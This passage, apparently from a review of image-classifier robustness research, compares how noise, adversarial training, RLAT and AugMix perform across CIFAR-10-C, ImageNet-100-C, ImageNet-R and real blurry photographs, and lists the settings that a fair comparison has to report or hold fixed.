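Researchers often use CIFAR-10 to decide which methods to test on larger photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned against this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of their ImageNet-C paper, reporting that corruption results on 32 by 32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. In the matching paragraph of the 2019 version, they dropped the warning and offered CIFAR-10-C.

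Kireev and colleagues' experiments allow a partial check, because they ran many of the same methods on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, whose images are 224 pixels wide. They used a ResNet-18 for both datasets and tuned the noise and adversarial training methods separately on each. The last column shows accuracy on the classes that ImageNet-R shares with ImageNet-100. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

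| Change from standard training, in points | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every image | +5.9 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Noise on half the images | +10.4 | +7.7 | −0.6 |
| L-infinity adversarial training | +8.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| L2 adversarial training | +8.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| RLAT | +9.5 | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| AugMix | +12.0 | +4.8 | −1.7 |
| AugMix with RLAT | +13.9 | +7.3 | 0.0 |

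The training methods rank in a fairly similar order on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C. The last five keep the same order, and the main exception is training with noise on half the images, which moves from third place to first. But the gains differ in size. L2 adversarial training improves accuracy by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10-C's small images and by less than one point on ImageNet-100-C's larger ones, which may be too little to matter. Training with noise on every image goes from a clear gain on CIFAR-10-C to a small loss on ImageNet-100-C.

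So the 2018 warning is right about the size of an improvement but too strong about the order of training methods, at least when researchers retune each method for the larger images. A method's lead on CIFAR-10-C is a reason to test it on larger images, though the lead predicts the result poorly.

### From synthetic corruptions to real photographs

None of the methods in the table improves accuracy on ImageNet-R, so it is unclear whether robustness to synthetic corruptions helps with changes that occur in real images.

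Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under both synthetic and natural distribution shifts in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The natural test sets use unmodified images. They include neighbouring video frames, objects in unusual settings, and ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the original ImageNet test set.

Accuracy on the original test set almost completely determines accuracy on ImageNetV2 for ordinary models. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better than its clean accuracy predicts, and call the difference effective robustness:

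$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed one, and β is a curve fitted to ordinary models. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero.

Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 for resistance to PGD attacks. Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors on test sets like ImageNetV2. But training on brightness changes or Gaussian blur did not give models substantial effective robustness on those test sets.

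Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found one case where robustness did transfer, from synthetic blurs to real ones. They collected 1,000 blurry Flickr photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes and compared errors on them with errors on ImageNet-C's blurs. DeepAugment, one of the methods they tested, passes training images through an image-processing network while randomly distorting that network's weights and internal values.

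| Error | Synthetic motion blur | Mean of four synthetic blurs | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 61% | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckle noise | 60% | 62% | 56.9% |
| With AugMix | 46% | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 51% | 55% | 54.2% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 39% | 45% | 51.7% |
| With L-infinity adversarial training, ε = 4/255 | 72% | 74% | 71.6% |
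| ResNet-152, ordinary training | about 52% | 58% | 54.3% |

(For ResNet-152, Hendrycks and colleagues print 66% on motion blur, but that is its corruption error relative to AlexNet. Multiplying by AlexNet's error of 78.6% gives about 52%.)

The rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.94 across the ten networks in their comparison. The gains are again smaller on real blur, where DeepAugment and AugMix together reduce error by seven points, compared with 20 on synthetic blur. With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate in the last column has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank AugMix, DeepAugment and the larger network, since their error rates are nearly tied.

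Hendrycks and colleagues present this as evidence against a sharp divide between synthetic and natural changes. It refutes the idea that robustness to synthetic changes never transfers to natural ones, but it is compatible with the low correlations Taori and colleagues found. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness transfers when the natural change looks like the synthetic one. Real blur looks like computed blur, but the photographs in ImageNetV2 are not systematically blurred or noisy.

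Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognise types of business from North American shop fronts and tested them in France, where the buildings look different. Error was 56.7% with ordinary training and between 55.4% and 59.3% with four kinds of augmentation. Robustness to synthetic motion blur is therefore fair evidence of how well a classifier will work with shaky cameras, but little evidence of how well it will work on new places or objects.

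Even on a single natural test set, a training method's benefit can depend on the network and training data. AugMix reduced error on ImageNet-R by five points for Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained on full ImageNet, but increased it by 1.7 points for Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet-100.

### Clean accuracy, network, data and training time

A higher score on corrupted images can also come from something other than the method that a paper proposes.

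Clean accuracy is the most common alternative explanation for a difference in these scores, but correcting for it can mislead, as it does with relative CE. On ImageNet-R, the gap between error rates on renditions and on ordinary images is smaller for Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained network (43.5 points) than for their ordinary ResNet-50 (56.0 points). But the adversarially trained network makes more errors on the renditions, 68.6% against 63.9%.

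For this reason, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's accuracy on the altered images. In one of their video tests, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. They did better than ordinary models with equally low clean accuracy, but worse than the same models without adversarial training. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

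The network's design can matter apart from its clean accuracy. In their 2018 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images, 25.6% against 23.9%, but had a better mCE, 73.4% against 76.7%. Differences in design can also reverse a comparison between papers. Kireev and colleagues' results for two networks on CIFAR-10-C are:

| Accuracy | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
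|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| L2 adversarial training | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| RLAT | 84.1% | 85.9% |

RLAT is better than L2 training on both networks. But if one paper reported RLAT on the ResNet-18 and another reported L2 training on the Wide-ResNet, L2 training would appear better by 1.4 points.

Less visible settings may affect attack results in the same way. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The features overlap, so changing one disturbs others, and they show that attacks can exploit this interference. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and other image datasets, they forced features to overlap with a narrow layer before the output. They also found that weight decay, a routine setting that keeps parameters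 small, can cause the overlap without such a layer. Two papers could therefore use the same design and training method but get different robust accuracies because their weight decay differs.

Extra data can help for reasons largely unrelated to its quantity. Taori and colleagues found that one model trained with Google's 300 million extra images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, while another trained on the same collection had −0.23. On ImageNet-R, training on about a billion Instagram images reduced a large network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that Instagram has many artistic renditions, which ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude. The test images may therefore have been much more familiar to that network, which is the same problem as overlap between augmentations and corruptions.

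Training time is harder to separate from the method, because generating attacks during training takes extra computation. Kireev and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 network for 150 epochs, but RLAT took 1.8 hours and standard training took 0.8. With equal computing time, the standard network could train for more than twice as many epochs, which might or might not improve it.

Studies also differ in whether they start from a trained model. Rusak and colleagues added noise while fine-tuning a trained ResNet-50, whereas Ford and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 from scratch. They also left different shares of the training images clean. The starting point, the architecture and the share of clean images could each explain why they reached different conclusions about Gaussian augmentation on ImageNet-C.

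### What a comparison has to report and hold fixed

The requirements below follow from these failures and from the problems with noise and attack settings:

| Report or hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Accuracy for every corruption and severity | Training with an L2 ε of 0.5 beats 0.05 on two corruptions and loses on 15 |
| σ, pixel scale and clipping for noise; radius, spread, angles and software for blur | "Gaussian noise of 0.1" can mean an L2 norm of 17.5 or 0.02 |
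| Norm, ε, steps and restarts for every attack | Two ordinary Fashion-MNIST networks keep 60% and 0% accuracy at the same stated ε |
| All augmentations, including those that resemble a test corruption | Training on motion blur gives 99.28% on MNIST-C's motion blur; training on everything else gives 94.71% |
| A set of dissimilar corruptions, unused until tuning is finished | Patch Gaussian loses about two thirds of its gain on unfamiliar corruptions |
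| Equal tuning for every method, on stated images | Changing ε alone moves adversarial training from 73.8% to 82.7% |
| Clean accuracy | The adversarially trained network has a smaller accuracy gap on ImageNet-R than the ordinary ResNet-50, but makes more errors |
| The same network and weight decay | L2 training on a larger network appears to beat RLAT on a smaller one |
| The same training data | Instagram images may already contain the kinds of picture in the test |
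| The same starting point, with epochs and computing time stated | At equal epochs, RLAT gets more than twice the time of standard training |
| Several training runs per method | Accuracy on Gaussian noise varied with a standard deviation of 3.75 points between three runs of one ResNet-18 |

Small datasets make most of this practical. At 1.3 hours per run, trying eight values of ε for L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about ten hours on one graphics card. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100 because such searches would have required too much computation on the full ImageNet.
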